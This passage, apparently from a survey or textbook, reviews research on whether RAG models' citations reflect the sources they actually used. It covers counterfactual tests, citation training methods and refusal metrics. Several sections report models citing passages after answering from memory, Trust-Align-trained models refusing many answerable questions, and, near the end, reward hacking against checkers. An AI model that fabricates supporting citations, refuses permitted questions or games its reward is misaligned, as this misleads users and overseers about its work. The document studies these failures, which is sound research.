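Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can treat a hedged statement and a firm one on the same topic as equivalent. Replacing its GPT-4o mini judge with the open-weight GLM-4.7 raised the share of faulty answers it caught from 92.0% to 99.2%, but also raised the share of flagged answers with no labelled error from 22% to about a third.

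False alarms do more harm when a system corrects flagged claims automatically. In the heart-guideline study, only 45% to 51% of the flagged claims were real errors, depending on how the system retrieved the evidence. The system rewrote the flagged claims, and these corrections introduced 17 of the 49 real errors left in its final answers. Masimov and colleagues also had the physician review 100 claims that the checker had accepted. Five were wrong, all near misses such as the threshold of 175.

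## Experiments that alter the sources

Comparing a claim with its cited source reveals most of the errors described so far, but not where the model got the answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one passage that names Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. A model could answer "Berlin" and cite the first passage either because it found the answer there or because it had learned the answer in training and then looked for a passage that agreed.

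Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They and several later teams have looked for it by altering the sources while keeping everything else the same.

### What each change can reveal

The simplest change is to remove the cited passage $d$ from the retrieved passages $D$ and ask the question $q$ again. The effect on the original answer $a$ is the fall in its log-probability:

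$$\Delta = \ln P(a \mid q, D) - \ln P(a \mid q, D \setminus \{d\}).$$

Some developers also use this drop as a training signal. A second design keeps only the cited passage, to test whether it is enough to produce the answer. A third replaces the fact in the passages with a false one. Other designs mainly test how a model chooses its citations. They leave the fact unchanged and plant the answer's words in an irrelevant document, or move or translate the cited document.

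Take the invented ferry again, which carried 260,000 passengers. The table gives made-up probabilities that a model answers "260,000" under each change.

| Where the answer comes from | All passages | Cited passage removed | Cited passage only | Figure changed to 387,000 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cited passage alone | 90% | 5% | 88% | 2% |
| Passages that repeat the figure | 92% | 90% | 88% | 2% |
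| The passages, though the model also remembers it | 96% | 92% | 95% | 6% |
| Memory | 96% | 92% | 95% | 85% |

In the first row, removing the passage lowers the log-probability by 2.89, which clearly indicates that the answer depends on it. In the second row, the drop is only 0.02 because another passage has the same figure, even though the answer comes entirely from the passages. The last two rows differ only in the final column. In both, the model can produce the answer without the passage, so removing it changes little whether or not the model used it. Only the test with the false figure shows whether the model follows the passages or its memory, because the two then give different answers.

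### Planting the answer's words elsewhere

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, an open-weight model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to cite documents. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a cited phrase from the answer, usually about four tokens long, added it to the end of a document the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. They kept only the reruns in which the original phrase reappeared.

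| Document that received the phrase | Reruns kept | Reruns citing that document |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

In one case, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. After the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

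In Wallat and colleagues' experiment, the model cited up to 57% of the altered documents. They conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were attached after the fact. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations and added a third, which is no evidence against the first two. A model could also read an answer in one passage and then pick citations by matching words, so a citation to an altered document is weak evidence about where the answer came from.

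The experiment also had no control showing how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted phrase. Citations can change by chance when a model regenerates an answer. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how search agents distribute citations, the decision to cite a particular document changed in 15% of 120 regenerated answers.

The conference version of the study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), adds a check on whether the altered documents lacked the claim. The model reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases when given only the altered document, compared with roughly 30% to 41% when given all the documents it originally cited. Most altered documents therefore probably did not contain the claim. However, the 30% to 41% rate is also low, which suggests that the answers were unstable.

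#### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model. They required exactly one citation per sentence and used settings under which the same prompt always gives the same answer. Rerunning the prompt without the planted words would therefore produce the same citations, so if a citation moves to a relevant but previously uncited passage, the planted words must have caused the change.

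The citation followed the planted words for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions (52 of 371), 14.8% and 9.1% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on questions from RAGTruth. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers had similar rates. The missing control can't explain the whole difference between 14% and 57%, because the model, the citation format and the choice of reruns also changed.

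Khan and Bhuyan also show how badly a rate without a control can mislead. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited those passages somewhere. But all of the original answers had cited them too, because the researchers chose the passages that way. This problem affects counts of citations anywhere in the answer. By a stricter count, which Wallat and colleagues describe and which includes only citations for the particular statement, Khan and Bhuyan found an effect of 11% to 20%.

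These results could also mean that the model is only following its instructions, because the planted words are in the passage. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited his biography. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The summary already mentioned the Joker, so a hurried human reader might have accepted it as a source too. Nobody has checked by hand how many of the moved citations are like this.

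#### Inside the model

A study of a model's internal workings also suggests that models choose citations by shallow matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

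For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the match between "Uganda" in the question and in the document was an important signal. Disrupting one of the model's attention heads, which pass information between words, removed more than 60% of the citation behavior. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences.

The model could thus cite sources through a process that does not depend on how it answers. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answer, so they could not show that the two processes are separate. They found the mechanism in one small model, which they gave one document at a time.

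### Replacing a fact in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answers came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. They looked for a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, then asked the question again. They labelled the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded unclear cases and questions that contained the value.

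| Model | Claims labelled | From memory | Claims from memory that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited sources for nearly all the claims they made from memory. When the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still gave 1037 and cited two of those passages. More often it followed the passages. For example, it wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967.

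The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years from the true one, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the correct one in the passage the first time, so the test shows which source the model follows when they conflict, and only indirectly which one produced the original answer. Abbas and colleagues accept this limitation and regard the small changes as the fairest test.

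In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value along with an objection, for example that 2029 was an odd year for the last season of *Jersey Shore* to have aired. The table counts these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Small leaks can badly distort the results. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting the titles and excluding questions that contained the value cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

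#### What the labels show about other tests

The labels can also test how well removing passages identifies claims that came from memory. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so guessing scores 50%. Removing one passage at a time scored 54% to 67% across the six models. Comparing a model's predictions for the disputed value with and without all the passages scored 70% to 88%.

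Even the better method mostly detects what the model knows rather than what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. At these error rates, most citations flagged as suspicious would be sound.

An entailment model did no better than guessing at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to language models choosing passages that agree with their answers. That explanation makes sense for unaltered passages but not for this experiment, because the changes had removed the remembered value from every passage. The citations for claims from memory were therefore content failures, which a good checker should have caught. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited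 claims from the passages, so a search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The result is better evidence that entailment models overlook wrong numbers than that language models choose passages that agree with their answers.

### Strict and loose instructions

The wording of the prompt can influence whether a model follows the documents or its own knowledge. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen systems questions without documents and kept the questions each system answered correctly. They then altered one assertion in a passage to support a particular wrong answer. They compared a strict instruction, to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, with a loose one, which let the model overrule the documents from its own knowledge. In one case, a model that had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" kept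 that answer under the loose instruction but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

The table shows how often seven of the systems adopted the wrong answer on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Model | Weights | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 22.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 33.5% | 22.7% |
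| Llama-3-8B | Open | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Closed | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 15.9% | 5.9% |

Averaged over all fifteen systems, the strict instruction raised the rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on three question sets. The large open-weight models behaved much like GPT-5.6, while the small ones adopted the wrong answer more often under both instructions.

Zhou and colleagues call this the misleading rate. A high rate is bad for accuracy, but it also indicates that the models relied on the document, as the strict instruction requires. The low rates do not prove that the models otherwise answered from memory, because the researchers altered only one assertion and any other documents in the prompt may still have supported the right answer. Replies that gave both answers also were not counted as misled.

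With unaltered documents, the choice of instruction made almost no difference to average accuracy on TriviaQA. In a separate test of two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 questions, the strict instruction made the models replace correct answers with the planted wrong ones more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 points. It did not clearly help them use good documents to correct their own mistakes. The systems gave short answers without citations, so the study tests whether answers depend on the documents, but not whether citations would reflect that dependence.

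### Moving or translating the cited document

The position of a fact can change its influence. In *RAG-Stress*, models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came at the end of the passage. In a paired check of two models under the strict instruction, the difference between the end and the middle was about 10 points. The effect of layout is less predictable. *CITECHOICE* reports that arranging a document's sentences as a list raised its chance of being cited by 6.7 points across 113 pairs, but lowered it in a subset that the researchers reran.

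Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, changed only the language of the document that a sentence should cite. They started with everyday questions and the English documents people had collected to answer them. OpenAI's o3 wrote cited reports from these documents, and automatic checks left 792 sentences with one reliable citation each. For each sentence, the researchers translated the correct document into eight languages in turn and left the others in English. Six open-weight models then received the documents and the sentence, cut off at the opening bracket of its citation, and had to predict the document number.

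| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 49.1% | 43.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 51.9% | 47.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.1% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.0% | 77.4% | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 76.0% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 80.2% | 78.4% | 74.0% |

Every model cited the English version most accurately. In a second test with one relevant and one irrelevant document, accuracy fell when the relevant document was in another language and rose when the irrelevant one was. Ki and colleagues conclude that a document's language sometimes affects models' citations more than its relevance does.

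The apparent preference for English may instead reflect how well the models read each language. A model that reads Swahili poorly will have trouble matching an English sentence to a Swahili document, and will be less easily misled by a Swahili distractor, even if it doesn't favor English. The results for questions in other languages also fit this explanation. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the question's language and the rest were in English. Machine translation may also have made some documents less clear, although the results held with a second translation system.

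A multilingual system is more likely to cite the wrong document when the right one is in a language the model handles poorly. o3 wrote the sentences, so the experiment tests how models choose citations, not whether their own answers depend on the documents.

### Citing memory separately

Wallat and colleagues propose that a system list "model memory" as a source when it answers from memory. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) develops a format for this and applies it to Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each part of an answer cites either an extract from the documents or an *internal reference*, a short passage that the model writes from memory with a confidence score. For example, if a user asks which Olivia Rodrigo album includes two particular songs and the documents mention only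 one, the model can supply the rest from memory and label it as such. It should refuse only if the documents and its memory together are not enough.

To set the confidence scores for training, Shen and colleagues had the model write several passages from memory for each question. If seven out of ten contained the right answer, the target score was 0.7. They then tested whether the scores were calibrated by sorting the internal references into groups $B_k$ with similar confidence and computing

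$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N} \, \bigl|\text{share correct in } B_k - \text{average confidence in } B_k\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the number of internal references. If all of them had a confidence of 0.8 and only 60% were correct, the error would be 0.2.

The researchers report considerable improvements on all five of their measures, which also cover correctness, support, and how convincing and concise the references are. But none of these measures tests whether the labels are true. A model could answer from memory and still label the claim with a matching extract from a document. An internal reference can also easily "support" its claim, since the same model wrote both. The substitution test would help check the labels, because an answer labelled as coming from a document should usually change when the document does.

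### Whether a reader needs more than support

A reader who only wants to verify one number needs only a source that supports it. The ferry operator's report is equally good evidence however the model arrived at the figure, although Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

The objection is weaker when the sources conflict. If three retrieved passages give 387,000 and one gives 260,000, a model that learned 260,000 in training can answer with that figure and cite the one passage that matches. The cited passage supports the answer, but the reader does not learn that the other three contradict it.

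Source dependence also helps predict what a system will do when its documents and its memory conflict. A support score measured when they agree can't do this, because a model can then score well either by reading the documents or by answering from memory. In the substitution test, Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer for 13.2% of the values it could produce without passages, but for 2.9% of the others. The risk of repeating an outdated answer is therefore greatest for facts that the model learned well and that have since changed, such as a revised dosage or tax rate.

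Greater dependence on the sources is not always better, as the 1967 iPhone example shows. A company may reasonably want its assistant to follow the current staff handbook regardless of what the model learned in training, while a system that searches the open web needs some resistance to false pages. A reader can check whether the sources support each answer, but a developer choosing a model for documents that change should also alter a few familiar facts in them, including in the titles, and check whether the answers change to match.

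## Training on examples and preferences

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to cite. DeepMind used people's ratings to teach GopherCite (2022), a closed model, to support its answers with quotations. Self-RAG (2023) trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to search when necessary and to assess their own drafts using special tokens.

Self-RAG cited well but often left out answers. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* reports that the smaller Self-RAG model had a citation F1 of 67.4 on ASQA, compared with 17.6 for the original Llama 2 with prompting. On QAMPARI, the ALCE questions that ask for a list, the Self-RAG model's recall of the expected answers was 2.3%, compared with 12.6% for Llama 2.

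Human ratings are expensive, so later developers mostly have models write or select the training data. The data come in two forms. *Examples* are good answers that the model learns to reproduce. *Preferences* are pairs of answers to the same prompt, from which the model learns to favor the better one.

### Keeping the answers that a checker accepts

The AGREE method, from Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, needs questions but no reference answers. The researchers took 4,500 questions and claims from three existing datasets and trained Llama-2-13B as follows:

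1. The untrained model writes several answers to each question from five retrieved passages.
2. TRUE, the entailment model that ALCE uses as its checker, compares every sentence with every passage. A program cites the best-matching passage if its score is high enough, and otherwise lists the sentence as unsupported.
3. The program keeps the answer with the highest average support.
4. The model trains on that answer, its citations and the list of unsupported sentences.

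The trained model can then flag its own unsupported sentences, and the system searches for passages about them. The model rewrites the whole answer from the new selection of passages, producing up to four drafts. In one example, a closed Google model was asked where the largest recorded wave occurred. Its first draft named Lituya Bay, Alaska, without a citation. The next search found a passage about a 524-meter wave there, and the new draft cited it.

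The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B.

| Question set | Citation recall: prompted | Trained | Trained, repeated search | Correctness: prompted | Trained | Trained, repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.8% | 50.5% | 62.0% | 45.8% | 47.9% | 51.0% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step) | 20.6% | 25.5% | 30.2% | 65.5% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| ASQA | 38.2% | 50.2% | 64.0% | 35.2% | 35.7% | 39.4% |
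| QAMPARI (lists) | 10.2% | 40.4% | 51.4% | 21.0% | 17.1% | 17.9% |

Training improved recall on every set and barely affected correctness, except on list questions, where the model gave fewer of the expected answers. Repeated searching raised recall by as much as 14 points but required processing four times as much text. Better examples helped almost as much, and Llama's recall on ASQA reached 58.5% with a single search when it trained on answers from the stronger Google model.

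These gains may be overstated, because Ye and colleagues used the same entailment model, TRUE, to select the training answers and to score the results. They acknowledge that both steps depend on it. They did not score refusals.

### Quotations first, then the answer

FRONT, the method in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, teaches a model to quote its evidence before it writes an answer. The developers started with real Google queries and retrieved five web passages for each. ChatGPT wrote a cited answer to each query and picked out the quotations that supported it. The developers then removed answers that ChatGPT rated uninformative. They also removed poorly supported answers, using a classifier trained on the human judgments from Liu, Zhang and Liang's audit of search products. About 8,000 examples remained.

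In the first stage, Llama 2 trains to write the quotations, each with its passage number, and then the answer. The second stage uses preferences. Both answers in a pair follow the same quotations, but the better one is ChatGPT's and the worse one comes from a small model with only a prompt. The training method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimizes

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

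Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. The model being trained gives an answer probability $\pi$, and a frozen copy from before this stage gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

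The table separates the effects of the stages for the 7-billion-parameter model. ELI5 is a set of open-ended questions that call for an explanation.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | ASQA: citation F1 | ASQA: correct | ELI5: citation F1 | ELI5: correct | QAMPARI: citation F1 | QAMPARI: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 17.6 | 24.3% | 4.5 | 4.5% | 6.2 | 12.6% |
| Chat version, prompted | 53.7 | 29.9% | 17.4 | 12.5% | 9.6 | 18.0% |
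| Trained on cited answers only | 65.6 | 40.3% | 41.2 | 9.6% | 21.4 | 12.9% |
| Trained to quote first | 67.4 | 39.0% | 46.2 | 10.0% | 22.5 | 12.2% |
| Quotations and preferences (FRONT) | 73.6 | 40.8% | 56.9 | 9.2% | 24.8 | 11.5% |

Ordinary training on cited answers accounts for most of the improvement. Having the model quote its sources before answering added 1 to 5 points of citation F1, and preference training added another 2 to 11. The base model is also a weak starting point, since it had no training in following instructions. FRONT scored 15 to 40 points higher in citation F1 than the chat version. Its answers were more often correct on ASQA but less complete on the other two sets. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with a citation F1 of 76.0 on ASQA.

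Annotators checked a sample of the quotations. Between 86% and 94% came from the passage that FRONT cited, depending on the question set. The figure was 93% for the quotations ChatGPT had extracted for the training data, so the model also trained on some false ones. A string search before training could have removed many of these.

The paper has no refusal scores, but Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) later retrained FRONT and measured its refusals in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. The 7-billion-parameter version answered every question in all three sets, including those the passages could not answer. The filter against uninformative answers may be the cause, since it probably removed most refusals from the training data.

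### Learning when to refuse

Song and colleagues designed their method, Trust-Align, to include refusals. They selected about 10,000 questions from the training portions of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 and combined them with different sets of passages to make about 70,000 prompts. For some prompts, they chose passages that resemble the supporting ones but do not contain the answer.

GPT-4 wrote the better answer in each pair by joining the known facts with their citations. If the passages contained none of the expected facts, the better answer was a fixed refusal. The worse answers were real mistakes by a trained Llama-2-7B, such as answering when it should refuse, refusing when it could answer, or adding useless citations. About 41,000 of its answers had errors, and the researchers kept roughly the worst half, which gave 19,000 pairs. They trained nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion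 parameters, first on examples and then with DPO.

Their refusal score averages two F1 scores, one for the decision to answer and one for the decision to refuse:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2x}{A+G} + \frac{2y}{R+U}\right).$$

The model answers $A$ questions and refuses $R$. The passages are enough to answer $G$ of the questions, but not the other $U$. Let $x$ be the number of answerable questions the model answers, however good or bad the answers are, and $y$ the number of unanswerable questions it refuses. Since $y = U - (A - x)$, the published scores and answer rates are enough to calculate both $x$ and $y$. The table gives both counts for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training.

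| Question set | Answerable, answered | Unanswerable, refused | Citation F1 | Correctness F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 594 → 436 of 610 | 59 → 210 of 338 | 75.5 → 83.6 | 58.9 → 55.0 |
| QAMPARI | 251 → 183 of 295 | 393 → 567 of 705 | 39.3 → 53.5 | 28.9 → 30.1 |
| ELI5 | 203 → 89 of 207 | 169 → 672 of 793 | 44.1 → 47.0 | 28.3 → 24.3 |

On ASQA, the refusal score rose by 12 points, but the model made about as many right decisions after training (646) as before (653). It gave fewer unwarranted answers but more unwarranted refusals. On ELI5, where the passages rarely contained an answer, right decisions doubled from 372 to 761, but the trained model still refused more than half of the questions it could have answered. Whether the trained model is better depends on how often the search fails and on whether a wrong answer harms the user more than a missing one.

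The citation scores cover only the questions a model answers, so part of the gain may come from skipping hard ones. The scores can also hide much of an improvement. After training, Llama-3-8B's citation F1 on ASQA rose only from 86.5 to 88.3, but the number of questions it answered rose from 14 to 535 out of 948.

For Llama-3-8B, the preference stage raised the citation score on ASQA by 7 points over training on examples alone, but left the refusal score about the same. The training data has to include refusals, though, because the model answered every question when it was trained without any unanswerable ones.

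### Rewarding a citation by removing it

AGREE, FRONT and Trust-Align all use another model to write answers or judge support. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, take the reward from the model that is learning to cite. Let $C$ be the full document, $E$ the sentences cited for a statement $r$, and $C \setminus E$ the document without them. If the citation is necessary, removing $E$ should make the statement less likely:

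$$\text{drop} = \ln p(r \mid C) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

If the citation is sufficient, $E$ alone should keep the statement likely:

$$\text{hold} = \ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C).$$

The reward is the sum, in which the term for the full document cancels:

$$\text{reward} = \ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

Suppose a model gives the statement "The island ferry carried 260,000 passengers" a probability of 60% when it has the invented ferry operator's full report. The probability is 50% when the model has only the sentence containing this figure, and 5% when it has the report without that sentence. The drop is $\ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48$, the hold is $\ln(0.50/0.60) = -0.18$, and the reward is their sum, 2.30. The table compares other possible citations, also with invented probabilities.

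| Cited text | Probability with cited text only | Probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the island ferry's figure | 50% | 5% | 2.30 |
| Sentence with the total for both routes | 8% | 58% | −1.98 |
| Both sentences | 52% | 5% | 2.34 |

The reward is clearly lower for citing the wrong sentence, but it is slightly higher for citing both sentences than for citing the right one alone. The formula does not penalize extra text. As in the earlier removal tests, a sound citation can also score low if another passage repeats the fact or the model learned it in training.

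Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another team had trained on about 45,000 cited answers made with commercial models. For each statement, the model proposed ten sets of citations, and the system kept the one with the highest reward, skipping most sets longer than 384 tokens. Doing this for every answer is slow, so they also made about 2,000 preference pairs. The two answers in each pair have the same wording, but the preferred one has the selected citations and the other has the original ones. They trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that leaves more memory for long documents because it doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

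| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Citation F1 | Answer correctness | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, prompted | 19.7 | 71.7 | 100 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 69.6 | 84 |
| With the best of ten citation sets | 77.5 | 69.6 | 93 |
| With preference training | 77.9 | 69.8 | 106 |
| With both | 79.1 | Not reported | 95 |

The scores are averages over five sets of questions on long documents. GPT-4o is the judge and gives credit for partial support, so the scores are not comparable with ALCE scores. SelfCite added about 5 points of citation F1, compared with 54 from the earlier training on examples, and left correctness almost unchanged. Claude's commercial citation feature scored 81.3 on the same test. Chuang and colleagues did not test refusals.

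To counter the preference for longer citations, the researchers had to add random nearby citations to the worse answer in a pair whenever it cited less text than the better one. Without this step, citations grew to 153 tokens on average, and F1 on one question set fell to 60.5, below the 64.1 before training. More training pairs also lowered F1, from 71.5 with 2,000 pairs to 64.4 with 8,000, when citations averaged 195 tokens.

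Chuang and colleagues also tried training without the commercial data. They made 11,000 examples by removing random sentences from documents and estimating how much each sentence affected the answer. With these examples and the preference stage, the instruction-tuned Llama reached a citation F1 of 69.9, but correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.7. They suggest that the model lost general ability because the examples contained only cited answers.

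### Released models and outside tests

Several of these models are public, and other teams have tested them. Chuang and colleagues reran LongCite-8B and measured a citation F1 of 73.8, close to the 72.0 its developers had published. On summaries of government reports, however, the two runs differed by 6 points, so a gain of that size on a single question set is weak evidence that a model has improved.

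Song and colleagues also largely reproduced FRONT's results. Their version, retrained from Llama-2-7B, had a citation F1 of 68.9 on ASQA and 52.7 on ELI5, both 4 to 5 points below the original results. Self-RAG's scores varied more on ELI5. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.4 on ASQA and 26.5 on ELI5 in the FRONT paper, but 63.5 and 13.8 in Song and colleagues' tests.

Newer releases include Pleias-RAG (2025), a family of small models that quote their sources, and IBM's citation adapter for its Granite models. In IBM's own comparison, the adapter's citations scored about the same as Llama-3.1-70B's.

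### A report of zero hallucination

Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six open-weight models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters to reply in English and Hindi. Each of the 135,000 training examples contains numbered passages and a reply that cites them, and the Hindi examples are machine translations. Pandya reports that hallucination fell to 0.0% in the three Flan-T5 models and stayed there through a final stage of reinforcement learning.

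The paper defines the hallucination rate as the share of replies with unsupported claims. But the same three models scored only 0.08 to 0.10 out of 1 on a second automatic measure, which uses an entailment model to assess factual consistency. If none of their replies contained an unsupported claim, that score should have been high. The two results may conflict because the hallucination rate counts only citations to nonexistent passage numbers, which is how Pandya defines hallucination for the reinforcement-learning stage.

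The results for Llama-3.2-1B fit this explanation. After training on English dialogue, it never cited a passage in English, and its English hallucination rate was 0.0%. Pandya suggests that the model avoids specific claims, but one sample reply confirms a restaurant booking with the reference number 1ZQDOZ1A, while the expected reply gives ENOALFAV.

The citation scores are also doubtful. Five of the six models ended with almost the same English citation F1, about 0.98. The smallest Flan-T5 model scored 0.96 before any training, although its replies shared almost no wording with the expected ones. This could happen if most of the expected replies cite the first passage, since a model could then score well by always citing it.

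Pandya also removed cited passages to see whether the citations disappeared. The citations disappeared in 81% to 91% of cases for the trained Flan-T5 models and in none for Mistral-7B, which suggests that Mistral had learned the format without tying it to the passage. Gemma-2-2B also scored zero, but according to a footnote, the trained model produced no citations on these test examples. Its score therefore can't show whether its citations depend on the passage, although Pandya draws the same conclusion about it as about Mistral. No human reviewer checked whether the passages supported any model's replies.

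### Where people want citations

Citation recall counts all sentences equally, but readers may want a source more for some sentences than for others. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one needed a citation more. The sentences came from eight categories based on editors' tags, such as vague, disputed or medical. Eleven models then judged the 2,596 pairs that remained after quality checks.

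People chose medical sentences most often, preferring them in 57% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the other category. DeepSeek's model matched people's choices most often, on 62.7% of pairs, followed closely by Qwen Max, Llama 70B, Claude and GPT-5. Llama 1B matched them on 50.0%, no better than guessing.

The next table shows how often people and models chose three kinds of sentence.

| Sentence | People | Llama 70B (open) | DeepSeek (open) | Command R+ (open) | GPT-5 (closed) | Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) |
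|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "citation needed" | 58.7% | 74.8% | 73.5% | 60.4% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| Names a person | 51.7% | 41.3% | 42.9% | 50.2% | 48.5% | 51.2% |

Llama and DeepSeek chose tagged sentences much more often than people did. Ando and Harada attribute this to the many "citation needed" tags in the models' training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. The same two models undervalued citations for names and, to a lesser extent, numbers.

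Ando and Harada then trained five models with DPO on about half of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Relative to each model's starting rate, agreement with people rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.1% for Llama 3B and 9.7% for Mistral Large, but fell by 1.6% for Llama 70B and 0.2% for Mistral Small. If these changes are applied to the earlier agreement rates, Mistral Large would be the best of the five, at about 65%.

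It is unclear how much room for improvement remains, because only one person judged each pair, which leaves the study with no measure of how often people agree with each other. The study also breaks down the results after training only by the eight categories, and does not show whether the models became more likely to cite sources for names and numbers.

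## Reinforcement learning for support, and how models exploit it

Training on examples or preferences uses a fixed set of answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model keeps writing new answers during training, and a program scores them:

1. The model receives a question with passages and writes an answer, choosing its words partly at random.
2. A checker compares each sentence with the passages. The score, called the *reward*, might be the share of sentences it accepts.
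3. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of high-reward answers more likely and those of low-reward answers less likely.
4. The updated model answers the next question.

Because the model's answers change during training, it can learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward that no fixed dataset would have exposed, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Checker errors are one such weakness, but a reward can also favor bad answers even when every sentence is judged correctly.

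### Comparing several answers to one question

A score of 0.75 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), now the standard method, deals with this by having the model write several answers to the same question and comparing them with each other. If answer $i$ has reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer's *advantage* is

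$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

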